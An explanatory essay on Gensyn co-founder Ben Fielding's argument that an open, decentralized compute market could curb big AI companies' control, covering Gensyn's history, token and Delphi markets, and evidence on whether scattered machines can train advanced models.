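# Ben Fielding's case for decentralized compute as a check on concentrated power in AI

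## Who Ben Fielding is and what Gensyn has built

Ben Fielding is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Gensyn, a company that set out to let anyone buy or sell computing power for AI over an open network. He argues that such a network could keep a few cloud companies and AI labs from controlling machine intelligence. In his view, their advantage comes from access to scarce resources, and the right software could open that access to everyone.

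### Compute and who has it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. During training, a program feeds the model data, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the next predictions slightly better. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text or other data, followed by post-training, which improves its reasoning or behavior. Using the finished model is called inference, and every answer takes a little more compute.

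Training even a small model takes a lot of computing. Gensyn's Open-1B is tiny by current standards, with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that its pre-training ran through 400 billion word fragments in 80,957 rounds of adjustment. That used 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs for almost 28 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. Gensyn used special software that made the run about five times slower than usual, so an ordinary team could have done it in fewer GPU-hours. But OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model from another group, was trained on ten times as much text.

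The hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the companies with the largest data centers. The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google belongs to both groups.

Gensyn starts from the complaint that big technology firms have privileged access to computing power and everyone else gets what is left. The venture investor a16z crypto made a similar argument in *Investing in Gensyn*, where it wrote that these firms beat startups through that access and the economies of scale of large data centers. In an essay on why training should be decentralized, Gensyn asks whether people are comfortable with one or two companies controlling all the leading AI systems. It also describes a more immediate problem, which is that small research groups cannot afford to test their ideas at a scale where the results would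 mean something.

Fielding and his co-founder, Harry Grieve, spoke to around 150 machine-learning researchers and engineers before one of their early funding rounds. Grieve described what they learned in an interview on Epicenter, a blockchain podcast, which Sunny transcribed as *Transcribe Epicenter Interview with Gensyn Cofounders*. Academics at top universities had supercomputers, and companies like Facebook had enormous clusters of their own. Most of the others struggled to get as much computing power as they wanted, and some had filled spare bedrooms with GPUs and fans. Fielding and Grieve have an alternative to sell, and 150 conversations are not a survey, but their account fits the arithmetic above. If a very small model needs 48 expensive chips for weeks, a large one is out of reach for nearly everybody.

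As an alternative, Gensyn proposes a protocol, a shared set of rules that lets machines with different owners work together, as TCP/IP does for the internet. The network would be permissionless, meaning anyone who followed the rules could join without asking a company or an official. A compute market built on top of the network would let hardware owners sell machine-learning work to whoever needed it.

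### From a shortage of GPUs to a blockchain

Fielding traces the idea to his own shortage of compute. In 2015 he began a PhD at Northumbria University with a home-built machine full of early GPUs under his desk. It was loud enough to annoy his lab-mates, the journalist Jeff Wilser (2025) recounts in *Ben Fielding*. His subject was neural architecture search, in which a program searches possible neural network designs for the one that performs best on a task. CoinDesk's *Ben Fielding*, a short speaker biography, describes his approach as evolutionary and his field as computer vision. An evolutionary search generates many candidate designs, keeps the better ones and varies them. This takes a lot of compute, because a researcher usually has to train each candidate at least partway to find out how well it performs.

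He was also interested in swarms, groups of separate models that communicate and learn from one another. Google was working on the same questions with thousands of GPUs in a data center. "I had lots of proposals, but I couldn't run them," Fielding told Wilser. He concluded that if compute was a hard limit in academia in 2015, it would be one for everyone once AI went mainstream. The shortage is plausible, but this is Fielding's own account, given ten years later in an interview around a product launch, and he may have made the path from that experience to Gensyn sound more direct than it was.

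Fielding finished the PhD in 2019 and co-founded a startup concerned with data privacy and people's control over their own data. He then joined Entrepreneurs First, a London program that takes in individuals, helps them find a co-founder and invests in the pair. There he met Grieve, who had studied econometrics at Brown University and led the data research team at Cytora, an applied machine-learning startup, according to Entrepreneurs First. They founded Gensyn in 2020.

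Grieve told Epicenter that before they turned to compute or a blockchain, they were working with banks on federated learning, a method in which each participant trains a model on its own data and someone then combines the results into a single model. Finding processors on which to train the models turned out to be a larger problem than the banks' data.

So the founders turned to pooling processors. Fielding reasoned that if Gensyn had to approve every hardware supplier, the paperwork would eventually limit the size of the network. But without approval, a stranger could take payment for a training job and return worthless results, so something had to check the work. In the existing research on checking other people's computations, he says, every scheme relied on a trusted third party to settle disputes. A blockchain seemed to remove that need. It is a ledger that many computers keep jointly,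 under rules for agreeing on each new entry, so the group can settle disputes without appointing a judge.

Both founders had been skeptical of blockchains until then, and Fielding had assumed that an ordinary database would do the same job. In this account, they turned to a blockchain to solve an engineering problem about scale. They were also worried about power, having bonded over free speech, censorship and Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. By the time of the Epicenter interview, shortly before GPT-4 came out, Gensyn's goal combined both concerns. Grieve said it was to give everyone the scale of compute that owners of large clusters had, in a form that no central entity could control or turn off.

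### Funding, test network and token

Gensyn raised $1.1 million in January 2021 and $6.5 million in March 2022, according to a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It became prominent in June 2023, when a16z crypto, the blockchain arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, led a $43 million investment. In its announcement, a16z crypto described a marketplace that would use idle hardware in smaller data centers, gaming computers, Macs and eventually phones, and that might multiply the compute available for machine learning by ten to a hundred.

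In early 2025 Gensyn released RL Swarm, its first product that outsiders could join. It let models on different people's machines do post-training together by criticizing one another's answers. A few weeks later Gensyn opened a test network that gave each participant a lasting identity on a blockchain, with payments to be added later. Fielding acknowledged that this work was at an early stage, describing RL Swarm to Wilser as "a somewhat hacky demo" of what the underlying infrastructure might allow.

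It is hard to tell how much training happened on the test network. In December 2025, the Gensyn Foundation's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar* (2025) reported that more than 165,000 users had trained more than two million AI models. Some months later, Binance reported more than 230,000 model trainings on the test network. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things, and neither comes with a definition of a trained model. Someone who joined a swarm for an hour with a small model on a laptop might count in one total or both. The figures show that many people took part, but they are weak evidence of how much useful training the network did.

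That December announcement opened a public sale of Gensyn's token, a tradable digital asset. Its stated uses are payments, governance, and deposits that participants risk losing if they misbehave. The foundation offered 300 million tokens, 3 percent of the supply, in an auction whose price cap valued the whole supply at $1 billion. That matched the valuation in a $16.7 million round that a16z crypto had led two months earlier. The sale would have raised $30 million at the cap. It drew $16.1 million in commitments, of which $11.7 million remained after refunds, Fielding said in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

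The main network, where transactions involve real money, followed in April 2026. Binance dates the launch to April 22, the day Gensyn released its first major application on the network. But in a story The Block published that day, Fielding said the main network was still some weeks away. The token began trading on exchanges on April 29.

### Delphi

The application is called Delphi, and it has nothing to do with buying compute. It is a close relative of a prediction market, in which people stake money on the answer to a question and the resulting price serves as a forecast. Gensyn prefers the term "information market". (It is also unrelated to The Delphi Podcast's *Ben Fielding*, an interview with Fielding by that show's host, Tom Shaughnessy.)

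Delphi was narrower at first. The test-network version, which Gensyn announced in *Introducing Delphi* in December 2025, let users buy stakes in AI models competing on benchmarks and paid holders of the winning model at the end. The current version takes questions on any topic. Before a market opens, its creator chooses the AI model that will decide the outcome, and the model's parameters stay fixed from then on. Once the model decides, traders who backed the right answer receive a multiple of their stake, and the rest lose theirs. Anyone who doubts the result can run the same model on the same inputs and compare. At launch, anyone could trade, but only invited users could create markets. Fielding said Gensyn would invite more users until the platform was fully open.

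A market's creator earns 1.5 percent of its trading volume if the market settles successfully, and the protocol takes another 0.5 percent. In its launch announcement, Gensyn (2026) promised creators a market "without platform gatekeepers taking a cut", which overstates the case because the platform does charge a small fee.

Fielding connects Delphi to his larger aim. He told The Block that markets like it will eventually drive autonomous machine learning, with models training on decentralized hardware and data and improving by trying to earn money from their knowledge. Delphi is meant to provide an incentive for training models on the network, but this is still a plan.

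### What is live now

Gensyn does not yet document any way to buy training work on its network, although Binance says that the protocol supports open training of models. As of November 2026, *Welcome*, the front page of Gensyn's developer documentation, listed three sets of tools. One runs existing models so that the same inputs give identical outputs on different hardware, and issues a receipt that others can check. Another carries encrypted messages between machines without a central server. The third is for building on Delphi. Gensyn has archived RL Swarm with other products it no longer actively maintains, and has posted a notice that no official swarms are running.

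The tool for reproducible runs is not fully open either. Its scripts are open-source, but Gensyn notes in the same documentation that the tool downloads proprietary components from Gensyn's servers, under Gensyn's license. Grieve had warned on Epicenter that networks which ship proprietary hardware create "a choke point of centralization". Proprietary software raises the same kind of concern, though software is easier to replace than chips.

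Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026, with Fielding as a co-author of the paper. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on six machines, with eight GPUs each, rented from Google's cloud. The audit is the decentralized part. Volunteers can each re-run one training step on an ordinary computer and confirm that it gives exactly the published result. Open-1B was a demonstration of auditing, so the use of Google's cloud does not show that scattered machines could not have trained it. Still, six years after it was founded to get around the hyperscalers, Gensyn used a hyperscaler's hardware to train its most prominent model. A larger successor, open-8b, is now in training, according to Gensyn's *News*.

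Gensyn has also changed how it describes itself. Its homepage, titled *machines that predict the future* after the new mission, calls the company a research and production lab. Its *Research* page lists prediction markets and forecasting ahead of distributed and verifiable learning. In September 2026 Gensyn hired Rafael Frongillo, a specialist in prediction markets, as head of research. The company still works on distributed AI, including a system published that same month in which each participant routes questions among the models available on the network. But it no longer mainly promotes a market for training compute, the product that a16z crypto said it was funding in 2023.

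### Fielding's financial interest

Fielding has a financial interest in his argument. Gensyn, which he co-founded, has raised more than $78 million, including the token sale, and investors valued the network at $1 billion in October 2025. If people come to believe that AI needs an open network and that Gensyn will provide it, the company and its token become more valuable.

The Delphi fee links the two. The protocol spends its 0.5 percent on buying the token and then "burns" part of what it buys, permanently destroying those tokens so that the rest become scarcer. The security firm Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the code, and its *Gensyn Buyback-and-Burn Vault* (2026) reports only minor faults. About 13 percent of the fixed supply of 10 billion tokens was in circulation in May 2026, so holders of the rest have reason to care about the price for years.

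The fee probably does little to support that price so far. The most popular market on Delphi's test network that Binance mentions, on sports, drew 87,000 traders and $4.88 million in volume, all in test tokens with no cash value. If the money had been real, the protocol's share would have been about $24,400, which is very little next to a billion-dollar valuation. The token's value therefore depends mostly on what buyers expect the network to become.

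## Fielding's argument in his own terms

Fielding has made his case a piece at a time, mostly in interviews with people inclined to agree with him. One of them, a16z crypto's *Why AI is so centralized*, is an April 2026 conversation between both founders and their own investor. Another, The People's AI's *Can AI Be Trusted?*, opened a podcast season that Gensyn sponsored. He gave the fullest account on The Delphi Podcast, recorded on March 28, 2025, whose host, Tom Shaughnessy, works with a venture firm and mostly agreed with him. Put together, the argument goes like this:

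1. Every model carries its maker's biases, which does little harm as long as people can choose among many models. Fielding said this in March 2025, and he had made a similar point about bias in late 2022.
2. Models will sit inside almost every use of technology, so their makers will influence people widely and in ways that are hard to notice. This also comes from March 2025.
3. Few people can make models, because few can get enough compute. The company argued this in Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022), and Fielding repeated it to Wilser in April 2025.
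4. Software can lower that barrier by making compute a resource that anyone can buy or sell. Fielding said so in both of the 2025 interviews.
5. So an open network would let many people build models, and no small group would decide what everyone else sees. He drew this conclusion in March 2025.

### Bias and the lack of choice

Fielding calls models "machines of bias" in two senses. In the technical sense, a model can only compress a huge amount of data into its parameters by favoring some patterns over others. In the everyday sense, a model reflects the opinions and background of whoever made it. He told The Delphi Podcast that if one person makes a model and a hundred thousand people use it, all of them take in that person's biases.

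The technical point shows that every model has to lean some way, but not that it leans toward its maker's opinions, or how far. A lean toward the maker's opinions seems likely enough, since the maker picks the data and decides which answers to reward, but Fielding gives no example of a model that has changed its users' views.

Fielding doesn't want to get rid of bias, either. People who dislike one model's biases can pick another, as long as others exist. He worries that building a model could become so hard that only a few people do it, and everyone else gets their views secondhand.

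He expects those few to have a lot of influence because he expects models to replace most of the software people use. The first attempts annoyed him because companies put chatbots in front of websites that already worked. Next, he expects models to build a page for each visitor. Someone who opens a bank's website to deposit a check would see a page made for that task, because the model had inferred why they came. Much of the information behind such pages would move from ordinary databases into the parameters of models, though he would rather a model didn't guess his bank balance. People sometimes notice when a social media feed changes its slant, because they see a lot of news they disagree with. A slant in which buttons a page offered them would be much harder to notice.

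Gensyn's 2022 example of why so few people can build models was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on about 1,000 GPUs. Training it on a single GPU would have taken roughly 355 years. By 2025 Fielding had a longer list of obstacles. A large data center needs a huge supply of electricity in one place, a way to cool the chips, chips that work together at high speed, and a local government that will tolerate the noise. Few sites are suitable, and he says the hyperscalers fight over them. He told Wilser that all this gives the big AI companies a "huge moat".

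In its documentation's *Overview*, Gensyn attributes centralization to the rising cost of capital and data as well as compute. A compute market would help with compute and perhaps with capital, since renting takes less money up front than buying. But it wouldn't give a newcomer the data that a large lab has collected.

Fielding's argument also depends on people using the new models. He accepts that someone with a year of conversations stored in ChatGPT is unlikely to leave it. So besides cheap compute, his conclusion requires that people can switch and that enough of them choose to.

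### The comparisons he uses

Fielding's main comparison is with TCP/IP. He says engineers argued for about a decade over how computers should communicate, then settled on a standard, and everyone stopped thinking about it. App developers now assume the connection will work. He wants them to treat compute the same way, knowing roughly what it costs without needing to know which machine does the work. In the 2022 interview that Sunny transcribed, he made the same point with HTTP, the rules by which browsers fetch web pages. Gensyn would run in the background of other people's apps, and most users would never hear of it.

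This is mainly a point about convenience, and a hyperscaler's cloud already offers much of it. Amazon's customers don't know which machine does their work either. The difference must be in who can join as a seller and who can turn people away. Gensyn makes that political point more directly than Fielding does, writing that the internet "blossomed because its protocols were open" and that TCP/IP was neutral ground anyone could build on. Fielding's version is that devices should be able to deal with each other directly, with no company in the middle.

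He contrasts this with Apple, which he calls a walled garden, where one company controls the devices and what happens on them. Apple has long used people's iPhones to improve the model in its Photos app, and Google has done something similar with its phone keyboard. So scattered devices can already improve a model together, at least when one company controls all of them. Fielding wants to do this across iPhones, Android phones, laptops and even fridges, and he told The Delphi Podcast that the only obstacle is the difficulty of the engineering. That difficulty is large, because an open network has to deal with strangers who may be cheating, whereas Apple can rely on software it put on its own phones.

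Fielding uses social media as a warning, because he thinks it was "a huge mistake" to let a few platforms take over. He would have preferred many platforms with different rules about what people may post, and an open standard that let people move between them. He says it is very hard to go back once everyone has settled in, and in March 2025 he thought AI had not yet reached that point, which explains his urgency. But social media fits poorly with the example of TCP/IP, because the big social platforms grew up on top of the internet's open protocols.

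His other two comparisons are about energy. In the first, electricity is crude oil, GPUs are refineries, and the calculations they perform are kerosene. A refinery owner can sell fuel without running an airline, and Fielding thinks a GPU owner should likewise be able to sell calculations without building a chatbot and competing with OpenAI. He admits that compute can't become a pure commodity like kerosene, because the market is too complicated, but he thinks it can get a lot closer.

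Fielding cites Bitcoin mining as evidence that decentralized compute can work. Miners earn money by running computers that secure the Bitcoin network, so anyone with cheap power and somewhere to put the machines can take part. That drew in people with hydroelectric plants and geothermal vents in remote places. Fielding argues that owners of such sites could run AI chips too, but today they have to wait for a hyperscaler to find them and negotiate a deal. With an open market, they could install the chips and start selling computing power.

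However, a Bitcoin miner doesn't need to find customers, because the Bitcoin protocol pays whoever adds the next block to the ledger. A seller of machine-learning work needs somebody who wants a model trained. Gensyn recognized this problem in 2022, when it wrote that supply and demand would have to start out roughly equal for the market to grow. The mining comparison makes it plausible that sellers would join the market, but it is much weaker evidence that buyers would.

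Gensyn's early supporters liked to talk about selling compute from idle laptops. Fielding includes MacBooks, but he also describes a seller with 100,000 H100s who knows a lot about running data centers and little about machine learning. That seller would be large but still independent of the AI labs.

### Who would build, and who would settle disputes

"People should have the right to build machine learning technologies," Fielding told Wilser. The idea had already come up in the venture firm Eden Block's 2023 interview with both founders. The interview notes, *Computational Liberty And The Future of AI* (2023), list the right to build alongside self-sovereignty and include the view that machine learning should be as accessible as electricity, but they don't separate Fielding's views from Grieve's.

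A right to build could mean that nobody may stop you, or that you can afford to do it. A permissionless network provides the first, but whether you can afford to build on it depends on the price. The electricity comparison is about affordability. In many countries, regulated or state-owned monopolies brought electricity to people's homes, so the comparison supports wide access better than it supports an open market.

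Fielding's idea of what people would build has changed. In late 2022 he was thinking about foundation models, the large general models that other people adapt for their own purposes. Their makers often keep the training data secret, so anyone who adapts one inherits biases they can't inspect. He proposed that people around the world train shared models on infrastructure nobody owned. Anyone could then copy a model and continue training it on their own data. According to Sunny's transcript, he said the result would be as biased as the world's population, rather than as biased as "a single company in California".

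By March 2025 Fielding mostly talked about personal models. Each of us would have one for life, and might pass it on to our children. He thinks human progress comes from the disagreements among eight billion people, so he wanted the models to disagree too, rather than reflect a single consensus with a little of each user's personality added.

Fielding's view comes partly from his data-privacy startup, where he saw how quickly people got tired of deciding how companies used their data. Usually a platform decides for them instead, and it picks whatever keeps them on the platform. A personal model could keep making those choices on its owner's behalf. But if everybody handed their choices to ChatGPT, he said, we would get a "homogeneous hive mind".

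It isn't clear that Gensyn's method would prevent this. In RL Swarm, models improve by learning from each other's answers, which could gradually make them more alike. Shaughnessy raised a version of this worry when he asked how to stop his crypto expert from turning into an art expert. Fielding answered that owners decide which updates to accept and can even keep two copies, one that has learned kung fu and one that hasn't. That's a good answer for an owner who doesn't want their model to change. But most people who join a swarm want a better model, and if they all accept the updates, some of the variety will probably disappear.

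RL Swarm improves models that somebody has already pre-trained, and Fielding accepts that a centralized cluster will always be the most efficient place to pre-train on data that has already been gathered. If large companies keep doing the pre-training, personal models will start out with the hidden biases he complained about in 2022. Later training may change those biases, but the owners still won't know what went into their models.

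Fielding wants code to replace contracts and courts. He told The Delphi Podcast that if one person's computer did work for another's today, the two people would sign a contract and a judge would settle any dispute. In the design that Gensyn published in 2022, one participant did the work, a second re-ran parts of it to check it, and a third could challenge the checker. The challenger and the checker then narrowed their disagreement to one basic calculation, which the blockchain performed to decide who was right. A participant who had cheated could lose a deposit. Gensyn has since changed much of this design but still aims to do without an administrator or a court.

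The network can check whether a machine did a calculation because that question has a right answer. No calculation can settle whether someone stole the training data or whether a model is too dangerous to build. Fielding doesn't say who should decide those questions, and Gensyn set out to build a network on which nobody could enforce the decision.

Grieve cares about that last part more than Fielding seems to. In the 2022 interview, Grieve asked for compute that nobody could switch off and for resistance to censorship. So he worries mainly about a company's power to stop people from building, while Fielding worries mainly about its power to shape what everyone else thinks. An open compute market would address Grieve's worry fairly directly, but it would help with Fielding's only if people built different models that other people used.

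### Regulation and safety fears

In the March 2025 interview, Shaughnessy said that American AI companies kept arguing for regulation that would protect them from competition. Fielding agreed. He thought fears about model safety had spooked OpenAI, which then used those fears for regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules in its favor. He thought much of the alarm had been fearmongering and gone much too far. He said the mood was turning back toward open source, and he expected the big labs to release more of their models.

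Fielding didn't name a rule that OpenAI had asked for or explain how it would have shut competitors out. If the fears really did spook OpenAI, it was at least partly sincere. A company can profit from a safety rule even when the danger is real, so showing that OpenAI stood to gain wouldn't show that the fears were exaggerated.

The founders had already criticized regulation in *Computational Liberty And The Future of AI*, where one of the takeaways is that regulation makes AI's bias and inequalities worse. That would follow from Fielding's argument if the rules cost so much to obey that only large companies could afford to build models, but not if they applied only to the largest developers.

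Fielding thinks AI could change what billions of people believe without their noticing, and he blames this danger on a few companies having control. But a network that anyone can use and nobody can switch off would also be open to people who want to build models for fraud or propaganda. Having many models to choose from doesn't help people who are harmed by a model somebody else chose. This is the most obvious drawback of his proposal, and he didn't discuss it in the interview.

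### From training compute to prediction markets

Gensyn's original aim was narrower than the argument above. Protocol Labs' *Meet Gensyn* describes it as an open marketplace for low-cost training compute. In February 2022 Gensyn projected that work equivalent to an hour on an Nvidia V100, a GPU then common in data centers, would cost about 40 cents on its network, 80 percent less than Amazon charged for on-demand use. Some of the supply would come from people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who earned 20 to 35 cents an hour from their GPUs and would soon lose that income when Ethereum stopped using miners.

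In late 2022 both founders still wanted to keep Gensyn narrow. Grieve described it as a "thin protocol" that only trained machine-learning models. Fielding said people should come to Gensyn for machine-learning compute and go elsewhere for anything else. He warned against attaching the company to popular trends such as NFTs (digital collectibles on a blockchain), because that would confuse people about what it sold.

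By 2025 Gensyn's aim had broadened. When Shaughnessy introduced it as a network that pools underused hardware to train models, Fielding said the description was "a little bit out of date". He now saw Gensyn as a layer of software between people with hardware and people with models. Wilser described the new vision as "the network for machine intelligence". It would let any two devices run the same model with the same results, communicate, and check each other's work. Models would stay on the network for generations, merging and evolving. Fielding also mentioned in passing that other people could build prediction markets on top of the network.

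A year later Gensyn built one itself, Delphi, which The Block described as the company's flagship product when it launched in April 2026. In an interview with a16z crypto that month, the founders still argued that a few companies control the data and compute behind AI, and that it needs open infrastructure. They also talked about autonomous AI agents with their own identities on a blockchain. Gensyn's intended users in 2022 were engineers who couldn't get enough GPUs, but by 2026 they included programs that act and trade for themselves.

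Delphi keeps the idea of settling disputes without a judge but applies it to a harder problem. The 2022 design only had to establish whether a machine had done a calculation, whereas Delphi needs a model to decide what happened in the world, and Fielding himself says every model is biased. Rerunning the model to check its answer would only reproduce the bias. Traders can avoid a market if they distrust the model that will settle it, which is the kind of choice Fielding wants people to have. Gensyn has also addressed the problem in its research, arguing in July 2026 that a market that started from a neutral AI report could require a larger vote in a dispute, which would make the result harder to manipulate.

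But Fielding's remedy depends on software that opens up the supply of compute. Even a very successful prediction market would be poor evidence that such software works.

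## Can scattered machines train advanced AI?

An open compute market can loosen the big companies' hold on AI only if separate machines can train advanced AI together. In March 2025, Fielding told The Delphi Podcast why he thinks they can. AI companies had been scaling vertically, by building one tightly connected cluster and then a bigger one. He said this is always the fastest way to improve a system at first, but each further gain costs more, and he thought AI had already reached diminishing returns. He saw a remaining reason to continue, "but it's mostly a marketing reason at this point", since the best benchmark scores attract users.

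He expected horizontal scaling to come next. Engineers would redesign the task so that many separate machines could share it, as they had done years earlier for processing large datasets. The redesign would be painful, but it might make training a hundred times larger once expanding the cluster by 10 percent had become enormously expensive.

Fielding accepts that one cluster is best for pre-training on existing data. But he said that people who object to the overhead of communication between scattered machines forget the overhead of bringing the data together. Models will keep needing new data, so companies will keep facing that overhead.

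### Sending a model over the internet

The simplest way to split training across machines is to give each one a copy of the model and a different portion of the data. At every step, each machine computes a change to the parameters, and the machines average their changes so that the copies stay identical.

For a model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters, those changes come to 20 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 27 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data center. Training takes many thousands of steps, and the home machine would spend nearly all its time waiting for transfers.

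In 2023, Google researchers published a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of the waiting. Each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before averaging its changes with the others', and the model ends up only slightly worse. Sending 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 also halves the data. Each exchange then takes the home machine about 13 minutes, or about 1.6 seconds per step when spread over 500 steps.

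That makes a 10-billion-parameter model look manageable, but larger models are still a problem. With the same savings, a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek v3, would need almost 15 hours per exchange, or about 107 seconds a step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training such a model over ordinary home connections without these savings would take 5,000 years.

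Memory is another obstacle, because DiLoCo needs every participant to hold the whole model. Gensyn's *GPT@home* notes that GPT-4 took up more than 10 terabytes during training, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Participants can instead each hold a few layers and pass intermediate results along, but then they have to communicate during every step. Pluralis Research, a startup, has compressed those messages by up to a hundred times and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

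Adding participants also makes DiLoCo less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern held, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

Gensyn developed its own method, NoLoCo, which Kolehmainen and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. DiLoCo requires all the machines to stop and average their copies of the model together, so a slow connection can hold up the whole group. In NoLoCo, each machine averages its copy with that of one other machine, chosen at random, and the copies stay roughly alike without matching exactly. The researchers tested it on models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, which learned up to 4 percent faster than with DiLoCo. They estimated that with a few hundred machines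 on the internet, each exchange would be about ten times faster than in DiLoCo. This would reduce the waiting, but each machine (or group of machines) would still need enough memory for its copy of the model.

These numbers also allow a rough test of Fielding's point about gathering data. A trillion word fragments, at four bytes each, take up 4 terabytes. With the simplest method, a machine training the 10-billion-parameter model would send that much in 200 steps, so moving the text would add little to the total traffic. With DiLoCo and the smaller messages, sending that much would take 200,000 steps, and the two amounts of traffic become comparable. But a lab can collect text once and use it for many models, whereas every training run needs its own exchanges. Fielding's point is stronger for data that devices keep producing, especially video, or data that people won't hand over.

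### The largest runs so far

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet in 2024. At its peak, the training run used 14 pre-approved sites with eight H100s each. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 as similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that used about as much compute. So INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size, but spreading the training across sites doesn't seem to have wasted much of the compute.

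*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a decentralized pre-training run that was the largest at the time. The model has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware could join the training. Participants trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, at very low precision. This made their updates more than 146 times smaller. They saved what they had left out and added it to later updates. Participants exchanged updates for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so their chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

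Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scored 80.6 percent to Llama 2's 84.3. It trained on about half as much text as Llama 2, but that text may have been better, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralization. It does at least show that strangers can train a fairly large model over the internet without severely harming its performance.

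Each of the strangers needed data-center hardware, though, with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round. This is closer to Fielding's seller with a warehouse of GPUs than to his network of phones and fridges. The participants also relied on a single large internet company, Cloudflare, for the storage through which they exchanged updates.

Covenant-72B was also small by the standards of the leading labs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment, so Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

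| Model | Where it trained | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved sites | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites at a time, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Company data centers | Under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | Company data centers | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. A Claude model just under Kaplan's limit would have used about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B was far below frontier scale, although *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Jake Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralized networks as training "frontier-scale models".

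Openness doesn't require scattered machines, either. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open model trained on compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The same rule of thumb gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Anyone can follow the training live, but the project depends on a wealthy donor.

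### Post-training in a swarm

Post-training suits scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Separate machines can generate the attempts using slightly outdated copies of the model, so they don't have to keep stopping to compare parameters.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 machines helped post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Most of the work was therefore the kind that is easy to spread out. But Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, despite the company's commitment to decentralized training.

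In Gensyn's RL Swarm, each participant trains their own model instead of a single shared one. Each model answers a question, critiques the other models' answers, and then answers again. The participant's computer updates the model according to how well it did. Because the models exchange text, they can differ in size and design, and a slow connection matters much less.

Gensyn's researchers, including Fielding, developed the idea further in *Sharing is Caring* (2025) with a method called SAPO. Each model learns from both its own attempts and attempts shared by other models. In the main experiment, eight copies of a model with half a billion parameters trained on puzzles that a program could check. Models that took half their examples from the others earned 94 percent more total reward than models that learned alone. Taking three-quarters from the others worked less well than taking half,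 and performance became unstable.

That's a large gain, but the models were very small and the puzzles had definite answers. When Gensyn tried the method with thousands of volunteers, one small model benefited from the swarm, while a somewhat stronger one did about as well alone. Sharing may help weak models catch up but do little for strong ones, which would limit its use for building advanced AI.

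### How large could these runs become?

Epoch AI thinks engineers could probably make training over the internet work at frontier scale by combining existing methods. It is less optimistic about finding enough computers. The largest active decentralized network it found at the end of 2025 had about 1/300 of the useful computing power of a leading AI data center.

Epoch AI estimated what volunteers might provide by looking at Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's personal computers. At its peak in the COVID pandemic, the project had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. People who expect to be paid might provide more. Bitcoin miners' equipment is worth about $30 billion, and spending that much on AI hardware would buy enough computing power for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

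Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade.

The faster trend may already be slowing. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out a little over a year earlier, so the increase was closer to fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that pace the gap wouldn't close.

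The large companies can scale horizontally too, by training one model across several of their own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from a community pooling its computers. A company avoids much of the difficulty because it controls every machine and can lay private cables between its data centers.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers, and exchanging updates between sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because it is simpler to run.

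Fielding argued that electricity, cooling and a shortage of suitable land would eventually hold back giant data centers. Epoch AI's calculation supports his view that training at very large scales needs to be spread across multiple sites. But it also shows that a hyperscaler could do this on its own hardware, without an open network.

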